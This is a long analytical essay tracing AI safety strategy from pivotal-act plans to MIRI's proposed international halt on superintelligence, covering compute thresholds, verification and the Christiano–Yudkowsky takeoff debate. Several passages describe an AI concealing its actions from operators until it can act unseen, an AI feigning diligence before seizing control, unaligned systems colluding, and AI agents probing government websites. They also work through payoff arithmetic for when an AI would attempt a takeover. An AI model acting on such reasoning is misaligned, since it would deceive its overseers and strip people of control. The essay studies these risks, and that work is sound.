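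Suppose they value a future they helped to design at 100, a future the others chose without them at 60, and a sovereign with a serious flaw at −100. If *p* is the chance of such a flaw, launching now is worth

100·(1 − *p*) − 100·*p* = 100 − 200·*p*

This is more than 60 whenever *p* is below 20 per cent, so the newest members would accept a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and everyone else would have to bear it too.

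The problem can arise without unusual technology. Cederborg also imagined a limited AI controlled by a large population of ordinary people, who can launch a sovereign only with a two-thirds majority. If 70 per cent favour one design and their share falls by a percentage point each year, they will lose the ability to launch it in a little over three years. They may therefore launch it before examining it properly.

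Cederborg argued that people who can build an AI that reliably pursues a goal may not be good at noticing what is wrong with the goal. His evidence was a flaw in a version of CEV in which delegates representing different people negotiate over what the AI should do. This version gave extra influence to anyone who wanted to hurt others for its own sake, and nobody noticed for many years even though the proposal was prominent. He concluded that researchers should start looking for such flaws now, since finding one makes people safer even if nobody has a good alternative.

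Wentworth objected that an act that does not buy ample time is not pivotal. Others pointed out that Arbital counts uploading fifty researchers as a pivotal act even though the researchers might fail, so the definition does not settle this. The likelihood of Cederborg's scenario is a bigger problem. He acknowledged that each added detail makes it less likely, and offered it as a counterexample to the claim that postponing the work is safe. It does refute the claim that there is no risk. But he also wanted people to rule out every such scenario before accepting a delay, which no plan could do. A project could reduce the pressure with rules that protected members' votes or required a long wait before any launch, though the limited AI might then have to enforce those rules against its own operators.

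If Cederborg is right, a limited AI would let people postpone choosing a final goal for a sovereign, but they should not wait to find out what is wrong with the goals already proposed. That work must advance far enough that a faction in a hurry could recognise a terrible proposal and would rather lose the vote than launch it, but it does not have to produce a complete account of human values.

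## 2023 to 2026: from a technical target to an international halt

After its main attempt to design an alignable AI failed, MIRI spent two years looking for another plan and settled on a political one. Its 2024 strategy update, by its new chief executive Malo Bourgon, lists three objectives adopted the year before. The first was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The second was to explain the danger to a wide audience, mainly in support of the first. The third was research, which would probably rank below both. MIRI thought humanity might now take on "a new megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period".

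### What MIRI kept and what it dropped

As in 2017, MIRI put ending the acute risk period before settling what kind of future people wanted. It still hoped humanity would eventually develop superintelligence, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if that never happened. But it no longer expected an aligned AGI to end the danger.

MIRI explained that it had until recently put much more hope in a technical solution, because an international agreement would obviously be hard to enforce. It changed its mind for two reasons. It had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and people outside the field had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that opened with a request for each guest's probability of doom.

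A senator's question is weak evidence that governments would stop a major industry. MIRI itself called such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work. Suppose someone's estimate of the chance that a technical solution works falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, while their estimate for a treaty rises from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. They should switch to pursuing the treaty, even though they have become more pessimistic overall.

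Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was still what MIRI did best. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

The new plan resembles Critch's pivotal process, but MIRI adopted it for a different reason. Critch worried about what a project would do while preparing to act alone, whereas MIRI had concluded that no project would have an AI it could safely use.

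### An off switch first

MIRI's stated aim is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it believes nothing less will be enough. Its smaller request is an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if governments later decide to.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from MIRI, compares this with other scenarios, including one in which governments regulate AI as lightly as they do now and one in which countries sabotage each other's projects or threaten to. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every scenario except the one with an off switch and a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report adds that countries could build the switch before agreeing to use it, since people who worry mainly about terrorism or instability might want it too. An AI disaster might then persuade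 countries to use it.

This assumes that a frightening but survivable disaster comes first. If AI improves as suddenly as Yudkowsky expected, governments may never get a clear signal to use the switch, which is a reason to prefer an early halt.

### What the draft agreement would limit

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a full draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs, AI chips and some research. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

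| Total training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, and monitoring during the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Companies could keep using the models they already have, but they could not train new ones on the same scale. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. The draft also sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training a model gets after its first long run.

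To enforce these limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the prohibition threshold in two years. A hundred hidden clusters of that size working together could reach the prohibition threshold in a week, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research on distributed training.

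Limits on computation are not enough by themselves, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take

10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

after *t* years. In a little over four years this falls below 10²², and anyone could train such a model without telling the authorities. The coalition could keep lowering its thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the draft's authors do not want.

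They therefore propose to prohibit or control research that makes general AI more capable or makes monitoring less reliable. If this slowed the improvement to 10 per cent a year, the same hundredfold fall would take about 48 years. At 50 per cent a year, it would take about 11. How long a halt can last therefore depends heavily on how well the research ban works. Even a ban that kept average progress slow would not protect against a sudden breakthrough. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, provided nearly two years of ordinary progress on its own.

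### How countries would check on each other

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement describes a Coalition Technical Body that would track chips from the factory onwards. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML builds, so inspectors could start with a few companies. A developer wanting to exceed the monitoring threshold would have to hand over code and data for review, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run. Either country could also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice and use its own intelligence agencies to look for cheating.

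Research is harder to watch than chips because it leaves less physical evidence. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar algorithms in the training runs they approve.

A country accused of a violation would have five days to respond. If the coalition's governing council confirmed the violation, it could require more monitoring or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could launch cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has its own draft treaty online, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is also modeled on nuclear arms control. In an interview with Exame, *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), Soares said governments should treat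 advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring.

### How long to halt, and what to do with the time

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues say it might last for decades, and suggest ending it only once alignment researchers have spent several years successfully solving alignment problems and agree about which methods work. They would also want strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue the work.

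According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares both believe that people should not attempt to solve alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather people enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. Soares also thought officials would find it easier to tell whether uploading had succeeded than whether an AI was safe.

This reverses part of the old plan, in which Yudkowsky's genie would build the brain scanner. Now people would have to build it without the genie. A commenter on the strategy update thought uploading was many decades away and breeding much smarter people by selecting embryos would take a century or two. Another, anticipating such doubts, argued that research on uploading should start immediately so that a short pause would not be wasted.

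The second commenter also asked whether developers could aim for AI that was superhuman only at neuroscience. The draft agreement might allow this, since the Coalition Technical Body could authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. An AI that only helped to scan brains would be much like the behaviorist genie, except that governments would control it rather than a secret project. But its makers would still have to show that it was narrow, and MIRI has never had a reliable way to show this.

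### Objections to a halt

Many people doubt that governments could enforce the agreement. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China would each verify compliance independently, so nobody would have to trust anyone. They acknowledge that this may not always work, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A country could also break the rules openly, and it could start a prohibited training run quickly because the agreement leaves existing chips intact, whereas rebuilding the industry from nothing might take a decade or more.

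Military enforcement creates its own risk. MIRI argues that states which understood the danger might attack a rival's project even without an agreement, and that the agreement gives them other options to try first. The council would review any attack to decide whether it was necessary and proportionate. However, the council's only initial members would be the United States and China, and it would act by unanimous consent, so it presumably could not condemn an attack by either.

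A halt would also delay whatever good superintelligence could do. MIRI answers that people can keep today's models and continue to build narrow ones. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026) describes an interview in which Soares said he wanted researchers to work on specialised uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

The case for a halt depends heavily on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. On the very optimistic assumptions that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths and that a halt would eliminate a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the halt would save 800 million lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people alive now. It would then do more good than harm if it lasted less than about 13 years. Justifying a halt of several decades requires a higher estimate of the risk, a lower estimate of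 the benefits, or some weight on future generations. Soares puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50 per cent, so the trade-off looks very different to him.

The third common objection is that the agreement would concentrate power. Governments would track chips and question researchers, and two countries would decide what everyone else may build. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. MIRI thinks it more likely that nobody would control it, in which case the reason to accept the new powers is to prevent extinction.

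The old plan would have given a similar veto to the operators of a task AGI. The draft agreement would give it to the United States and China, which, unlike those operators, would not also have an AI far stronger than anyone else's.

Some critics also say that the draft lacks an exit plan. If chips and ideas accumulated during a long halt, AI might improve suddenly when the halt ended. The usual reply is that a coalition able to stop AI could also let it resume slowly. That seems right as long as the coalition survives, but a member can leave after a year's notice.

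### Where the limited system survives

Other researchers still want to build a limited AI whose safety people can check. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. A typical task would be balancing an electricity grid. Experts would write a mathematical model of the grid and state what must never happen, such as a blackout in a hospital. An AI would then propose a way to run the grid and prove that the chance of breaking this rule is below some limit, and a simple program would check the proof. This approach needs theory about models, probability and proof, so nobody has to describe human values or understand how the AI thinks. But if the proof allows a risk of one in a million and the model has a 1 per cent chance of leaving out something important, the real risk could be about 1 per cent. Bird and Layzell's circuit, which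 turned into a radio, shows how easily a model can leave out something important. As of late 2026, nobody has a model detailed enough for a task that would end the acute risk period, so the approach is better suited to bounded industrial jobs.

A second group of proposals also relies on one decisive task, but the task is alignment research. This was the goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which no longer exists, and it is a focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. These proposals depend little on agent foundations, but they require an early AI that is either aligned or safe to use while misaligned, and people who can tell good alignment research from bad. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first AGIs could solve the problem quickly, and point out that using stronger ones would be more dangerous. In 2025 they also complained that no company had published a detailed plan. Anthropic's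 agents have since beaten human researchers on one alignment problem, though that problem had a clear measure of success.

### Steps towards an agreement in 2026

Support for slowing down grew quickly in the summer of 2026. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Later that month, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help develop a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

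Most of these people were not asking for MIRI's halt. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter, as saying that he and most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". That pace would involve many more training runs of the kind the draft agreement would prohibit. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti points instead to a bill to prohibit superintelligence that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced in September, and to similar legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced in the United States.

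The public argument intensified that month when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes his appeal to other researchers to stop putting their heads down and "call for different conditions". OpenAI then paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). This was a pause by one company on its own terms, since OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

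In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a more ambitious version of that idea. He proposes that a leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody follows. The company would lose less than if it stopped for good, and the pause could show rivals that the company was serious. The pause would not remove the danger by itself. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that even if the whole United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

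Governments have moved more slowly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September, and CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* described a new channel between them. Six companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. At about the same time, according to the Associated Press, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

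MIRI had suggested that the two countries might reach a treaty in stages. They would first track their own chips and research, and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other about major training runs, before negotiating limits on training. The September channel resembles one part of the second stage, but neither the dialogue nor the accord limits AI training.

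MIRI is trying to persuade American officials that China would negotiate. In October it updated a memo that collects Chinese statements since 2017 in favour of international cooperation on AI. Even if China is willing, talks may take too long, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991. Soares told Exame that there isn't time for decades of negotiation, but that countries often reach agreements quickly in a crisis.

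There is also a technical reason to hurry. The 2025 draft focuses on training because Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models were not dangerous. They warned that once AI could do much of the work of developing AI, governments would also have to control how people used those models, which would require more invasive monitoring. Anthropic's reports of how much of that work Claude already does suggest that a treaty written for the AI of 2025 may soon be too weak.

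## 2018 to 2026: whether gradual takeoff removes the target

MIRI turned to governments because it no longer expected anyone to have an AI safe enough for a pivotal act. Other researchers doubted that a pivotal act was the right goal. Taylor remarked in 2017 that pivotal acts mostly make sense in a local takeoff. One of her main worries was that if many systems of similar strength developed together, those with inhuman goals would find a way to cooperate, and one well-behaved system would not obviously prevent that.

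The case for a limited AI with one decisive job depends on four premises:

1. One project gains a lead that it can use.
2. Its unaligned rivals could still cause a catastrophe.
3. Nobody can correct the critical attempt if it fails.
4. No milder measures would end the danger.

A gradual takeoff affects each premise differently, so it could ruin the plan without making anyone safe.

### Christiano's test

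In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. His test for gradual takeoff was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. AI Impacts quotes a companion test, an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9 per cent a year, roughly three times the usual rate, so people should see the economy speed up well before AI becomes overwhelming.

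Christiano also argued from investors' incentives. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker AI that could still transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The first company to build an AI capable of takeover would then face rivals that already had money and strong AI of their own.

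Human evolution is an awkward example for this view, because humans have vastly more influence than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. Christiano replied that natural selection had not optimized chimpanzees for usefulness. He expected the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly because developers are trying to make it useful.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. Yudkowsky objected that having most of a technology often gives people very little of its effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also thought a small change in design can add many abilities at once, since evolution did not need many new genes to get from something like a chimpanzee to a species that builds nuclear plants. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and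 leaving everyone else to disprove it. His complaint about the burden of proof is fair, but he chose his examples because they were sudden, and somebody else could make a long list of technologies that improved steadily.

Economic growth may also be a poor test of gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone, because regulations would hold back earlier systems. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to output if approval and manufacture still take months. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* likewise argues that people give world output too much weight in these forecasts.

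*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test for a slow takeoff. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose both parts grow smoothly, with the AI part starting at a thousandth of world output and the rest growing by 3 per cent a year. If the AI part triples every year, world output completes a four-year doubling after about 6.2 years, and the first one-year doubling begins about two months later, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins after about 4.6 years, roughly four months before the four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff counts as fast.

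The test also leaves out locality, which matters more for a pivotal act. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Lowering the risk without a decisive act

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, begins with 19 points of agreement. Christiano thought AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. Even in the gradual takeoff he expected, AI would take years, and possibly only months, to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable.

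He nevertheless called the idea of a pivotal act "misguided". He thought aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the risk. They could also use up what he called "free energy", opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems have already found and fixed the easy security flaws in the world's computers, an escaped AI has fewer computers it can take over.

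Some invented numbers show how such modest improvements could be enough. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 10 per cent a year, the total risk over 20 years is about 88 per cent. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the total risk never rises above about 19 per cent. The second case involves no decisive act in any single year, but the risk has to keep falling, and a 19 per cent chance of catastrophe is still terrible.

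*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) had earlier described a condition under which aligned AI could compete in a world with many AI systems. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying a strategy. If an unaligned AI would build factories and invest the profits, people with aligned AI can do the same. If they begin with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

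But safety precautions may slow the aligned systems down. Suppose the unaligned systems' resources grow by a factor of 2.2 each time the aligned systems' resources double. An initial advantage of 99 to 1 would then disappear after about 48 doublings, which would take 48 years if each doubling took a year, but only four years if each took a month. Even a small handicap would eventually erase the aligned systems' lead unless people used the time to remove the handicap or to stop the unaligned systems.

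Destruction is a harder problem, because an unaligned AI could release a disease that kills people and leaves computers running. People with aligned AI would not benefit from copying that strategy. They also have to follow laws and settle disagreements, which a single AI may not have to do.

Wei Dai raised a further problem in his exchange with Christiano. An aligned AI that defers to people may also defer to their mistakes, which unaligned systems could exploit. For example, people might refuse a complicated investment because they do not understand why it is valuable. Christiano replied that the AI he meant would not be limited to narrow orders such as "start a car company". It could aim to acquire resources that its user could later direct to any purpose, while keeping the user in control. Dai thought Christiano was switching between a narrow idea of what people want, which makes an AI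 safe, and a broad one, which makes it competitive. Christiano answered that he had always meant what people would want on reflection. That resolves the apparent contradiction, but what people would want on reflection is harder for an AI to learn than the orders given to a task AGI.

Dai also said that if strategy stealing did not work, or was not worth pursuing, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AI, or to have the world's governments coordinate to prevent it. The first option is close to the old target and the second to the treaty.

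In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned whether AI development would centre on general agents. He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded kind of work, with some developing other services. Limited systems would then be ordinary products. A hospital might use one service to read scans and another to suggest treatments, and neither would need a plan for the hospital's future. This makes it easier to believe that useful AI can be limited, but somebody could still combine services into an agent with goals of its own.

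### A lead that a project could use

Gradual takeoff weakens the first premise most. In their debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed AlphaGo, which had done far better than earlier Go programs. Christiano thought a large jump was easier in a field where nobody had spent much money. DeepMind brought a large team to a problem that only small groups had worked on before, whereas a company developing AGI would be competing with an industry that was already spending all it could.

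Yudkowsky doubted that competition would keep AI companies at the same level. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had shocked people who predicted protein structures for a living, and he thought only DeepMind knew how to combine so many separate ideas in one system. Another company like that could emerge. But DeepMind was far ahead on one problem, and a pivotal act would require a lead in general ability over companies that were all pursuing it.

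Public benchmarks are the easiest way to measure a lead. Suppose a new company takes first place every seven weeks. In a 2021 conversation that preceded *AGI Ruin*, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a window of three months to two years. Seven weeks is about half of the shorter period and about a fifteenth of the longer one, which is also the lead that Yudkowsky considered adequate in 2017.

However, these figures measure different things. A company that falls to second place after seven weeks is still one of the few with AGI, so the 2021 window stays open. The lead can change often even while everyone else is far behind the top three. Estimating the window requires knowing how long the tenth or twentieth group takes to match the first, including groups that use models anyone can download.

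Public scores can also put the companies in the wrong order. Yudkowsky expected the most dangerous system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale. Suppose company A releases a model seven weeks after company B releases an equally good one, but A tested its model privately for 17 weeks and B for only four. A had its model six weeks before B, although the public record shows A behind. Scores can also make companies look closer than they are if all their models score near the maximum, or if a rival has trained for the benchmark without gaining the same general ability.

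The length of a lead also depends on whether one compares companies or countries. Companies in the same country keep overtaking each other, so the country can have a longer lead than any of them. Scher and colleagues, for example, gave the United States a lead of about six months over China. A government that could direct all of its country's companies might use a lead that none of them could use alone.

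How much anyone can do with a lead depends on the AI. If a genie had already built its brain scanner, seven weeks would give the uploaded researchers centuries to think. If the project's staff still had to design the scanner, test it on animals and satisfy themselves that the genie was safe, seven weeks would probably not be enough to begin.

A seven-week lead could also become more valuable late in a gradual takeoff. Christiano suggested that AI might first make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast, then double its speed again after six months, and again after three. If each further doubling took half as long as the one before, all of them would fit into a year. Nothing real could follow that curve to the end, but along the way a project seven weeks ahead would gain a growing advantage in speed. It would work about 1.1 times as fast as its rival at the start of the year, twice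 as fast six weeks before the end, and about 17 times as fast three days before the end. This assumes that the rival cannot buy or copy the leader's tools.

METR estimated in October 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold, mostly due to AI, which suggests that one company may be near the start of such a curve. But Christiano's condition concerned the speed of the entire field, and a faster rise in one company's benchmark scores is weaker evidence than a field-wide speedup would be. A single doubling also doesn't show that the next will take six months, because the need for chips, electricity and experiments may slow it down.

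Still, the way this happened fits Christiano's picture reasonably well. In 2021 he predicted that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and no catastrophe has followed. Yudkowsky had also expected coding assistants to improve in jumps and acquire imitators, so their arrival does not refute him, but it does count against any view in which AI is nearly useless for research until shortly before it takes over.

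### Rivals that can still cause a catastrophe

More projects mean more chances for somebody to make a fatal mistake. If three projects each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk is about 3 per cent. With 30 projects it is about 26 per cent, and making one of them perfectly safe would reduce that by less than one percentage point.

The calculation assumes that each project is strong enough to cause the catastrophe whatever the others do. Christiano disputes this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects that by the time an AI could overwhelm people with molecular machines, other systems will either have killed people by less exotic means or have transformed human research. A project that would have been deadly in 2018 might therefore face far better defences. If defences improve faster than the number of projects grows,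 the risk could fall even as AI spreads.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on the kind of attack. Aligned AI can help repair a software flaw as soon as it finds one, and companies can distribute the repair within hours. But protecting everyone from an engineered disease may require vaccines, factories and the cooperation of billions of people. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so a world with a thousand cautious AI users and a single reckless one could still be very dangerous.

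The mistakes might also be connected. If all 30 projects use the same training method, a hidden fault could appear in all their systems in the same month. The chance of a catastrophe would then be lower than 26 per cent in most years, but if one occurred, there might be no competitor with an aligned system to contain it.

In his 2017 exchange with Taylor, Cotton-Barratt had also noted that conflict among several unaligned systems with different goals would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, though he did not find the prospect comfortable. Yudkowsky worries that such systems would cooperate against people. Christiano thinks early systems will be too messy to inspect each other's code and make reliable agreements that way. He also thinks developers could train one AI to raise strong objections to another's proposals without relying on it to be loyal. For example, they could reward a system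 for finding a flaw in a rival's design that human engineers later confirm. This would be less useful for flaws that the engineers could not recognise.

A gradual takeoff therefore does not refute the second premise and may strengthen it. With many strong projects, somebody would have to make all of them safe or be able to defend against the unsafe ones.

### Whether anyone can correct the critical attempt

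In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there may be a critical attempt after which people cannot recover from failure, but he argues that this doesn't rule out learning something useful beforehand. Similarly, a surgeon who has only one chance at a particular emergency operation can still practise on simulations and learn from other operations.

He expects developers to keep training AI as it becomes more capable, rather than train a weak system once, suddenly make it superintelligent, and hope that its good behaviour survives. He therefore considers animal breeding a better comparison than natural selection. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably have those traits throughout the present range of human ability. If the cleverest friendly humans kept supervising the breeding, he expects it would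 fail only far beyond that range.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI's incentives could change suddenly even while its abilities improved smoothly. In his debate with Christiano, he gave the example of an AI that can hide its actions from its operators. Such an AI has a reason to wait while it expects them to notice something, but can act once it is confident that they will notice nothing. The improvement from 95 per cent to complete concealment might be small, but the operators would see good behaviour before it and might see nothing of what the AI did afterwards.

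Christiano replies that researchers can study deception itself in weaker systems. For instance, they might train a small model to behave well only when it detects an observer, then test ways to expose it. He accepts that undetected deception would hide other problems. But if researchers fail to solve deception, they die whether or not they missed the other problems, and if they solve it, they can see those problems. The problems that deception might hide therefore add less to the total risk than Yudkowsky's argument suggests.

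He also thinks that continual training selects against an AI that hides its abilities until later. Developers keep the versions that do impressive work, so an AI able to design molecular machines should have predecessors that did something slightly less impressive. These would give people warning of what such systems can do, but not necessarily of what they want, since an AI might work hard in training for the same reason that an ambitious employee works hard before demanding control of the company.

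Companies also may not use the extra time for experiments. Christiano believes they can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market may not force them to solve it. He sees this as much more of an institutional problem than a scientific one. One reader of his reply was more hopeful, because some customers, such as electricity grid operators, can't use an AI that keeps doing unsafe things and will demand reliability. But a company might fix the faults its customers see and leave a rarer, more dangerous one unfixed.

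The same disagreement returned in 2025, after the philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rob Bensinger replied, and MacAskill answered him. MacAskill did not expect a sudden jump to godlike ability, and he distinguished an AI that is imperfectly aligned from one that would try to take over. He suggested that developers could make an AI risk-averse, so that it would prefer a guaranteed salary to a gamble on ruling the world.

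Suppose a salary gives an AI 99 per cent of the satisfaction it could get from unlimited power, and failure gives it nothing. If the AI believes there is a 90 per cent chance that people will keep their promise, it should attempt a takeover only if it puts its chance of success above about 89 per cent. If it believes there is a 50 per cent chance that people or later AIs will replace it, the threshold falls to about 50 per cent. So besides depending on the AI's attitude to risk, the proposal works only if people can make the peaceful option safer than rebellion and the AI believes them.

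One reply to MacAskill was that a very powerful AI might think it more dangerous to trust humans than to take over. Another person in the exchange agreed that this could be true of extremely powerful systems, but thought moderately powerful ones would usually prefer payment. Those systems might then do enough safety research to prevent the more dangerous kind from existing. This is similar to Ngo's hope in 2021. It is much more plausible if moderately powerful systems remain the strongest available for several years rather than a week.

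Yudkowsky and Soares gave a more general answer to gradualism in the book, arguing that even a clever scheme for getting many attempts must itself work on the first attempt. If developers plan to use each AI to supervise a slightly stronger one, for example, they have to be right that the first supervisor is loyal and that it will notice when the next one is not. This is correct about the last line of defence, but developers can still learn from earlier experience by testing parts of the scheme on systems too weak to exploit its failure. The third premise therefore remains in dispute, and a slow takeoff would not settle it without evidence that what developers learned from weaker systems remained true of stronger ones.

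### Milder ways to end the danger

Christiano accepts that a ban on powerful AI would require a kind of international cooperation that has often failed. In 2019 he gave humanity about an even chance of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence. But he compares a ban with the alternative of a laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers. Such a laboratory could also dictate almost anything else, so governments would see it as a threat to their existence. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says that successful policy would be historically unusual but still seems much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is overall.

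A gradual takeoff gives governments more opportunities to respond to AI and to notice a laboratory planning to act alone. Governments should see strange events before the decisive ones. If the economy is already growing by 20 per cent a year and AI has caused several serious accidents, a minister can imagine the danger more easily than she could have in 2018, which makes it easier for her to support controls.

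Yudkowsky did not think strange events would make governments behave sensibly. In his exchange with Christiano, he pointed out that COVID-19 came in fairly predictable waves and American regulators still moved slowly. He also argued that an AI able to transform the world briefly would not be enough if nobody could use it to prevent the world from ending. If it took much longer than six months to get from that AI to one that could be used this way, he argued, somebody else would build an AI that improved itself beyond control.

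That reply is right that nothing on Christiano's list permanently prevents a reckless group from building an unaligned AI. Better research, convincing demonstrations and fewer opportunities for an unaligned AI only lower the risk. Christiano can answer that permanence is unnecessary if the risk keeps falling. Whether it keeps falling depends on what happens when powerful AI becomes cheap. If a small group can eventually build a system that no defence can contain, people need a way to stop the group from building it, even if most of the world's AI is well aligned.

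Some critics thought the term "pivotal act" distracted people from smaller improvements, which more often make a complicated industry safe. Aviation became safer through better engines, training, inspections and air traffic control, without any single measure that ended crashes. But the comparison assumes that people will still be able to learn from AI accidents, as airlines learn from crashes.

### Where the target could go

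The target could disappear altogether if many developers built systems of similar strength, learned to repair their faults and used them to defend everyone else. A project that prepared to save the world by itself would then be unnecessary and would mainly frighten others. Evidence for this would include alignment methods that kept working on successive generations of stronger models, and defences that improved faster than methods of attack. A close race between companies would not be enough evidence, because they could all be building unsafe systems.

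A pivotal act might still be needed, but no company could carry it out. Companies might overtake each other every few weeks while a handful of governments controlled nearly all the chips. If one reckless group could still cause a catastrophe, those governments would have a reason to act together. They might use limited AI systems for bounded tasks, such as inspecting software, monitoring computing centres or designing equipment for checking an agreement, but the coalition itself would carry out the pivotal act. This outcome would be more likely if well-aligned systems were clearly slower or more expensive than the rest, since competition would then keep pushing people towards unsafe ones. It would also be more likely if countries kept leads of many months while individual companies did not.

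A state could try to do the same thing alone. It could merge its leading companies, take their chips and forbid them to share research. These policies would make a widely distributed takeoff more local, even without a technical breakthrough. The state would then face the old questions about who commands the AI and what rivals will do when they find out.

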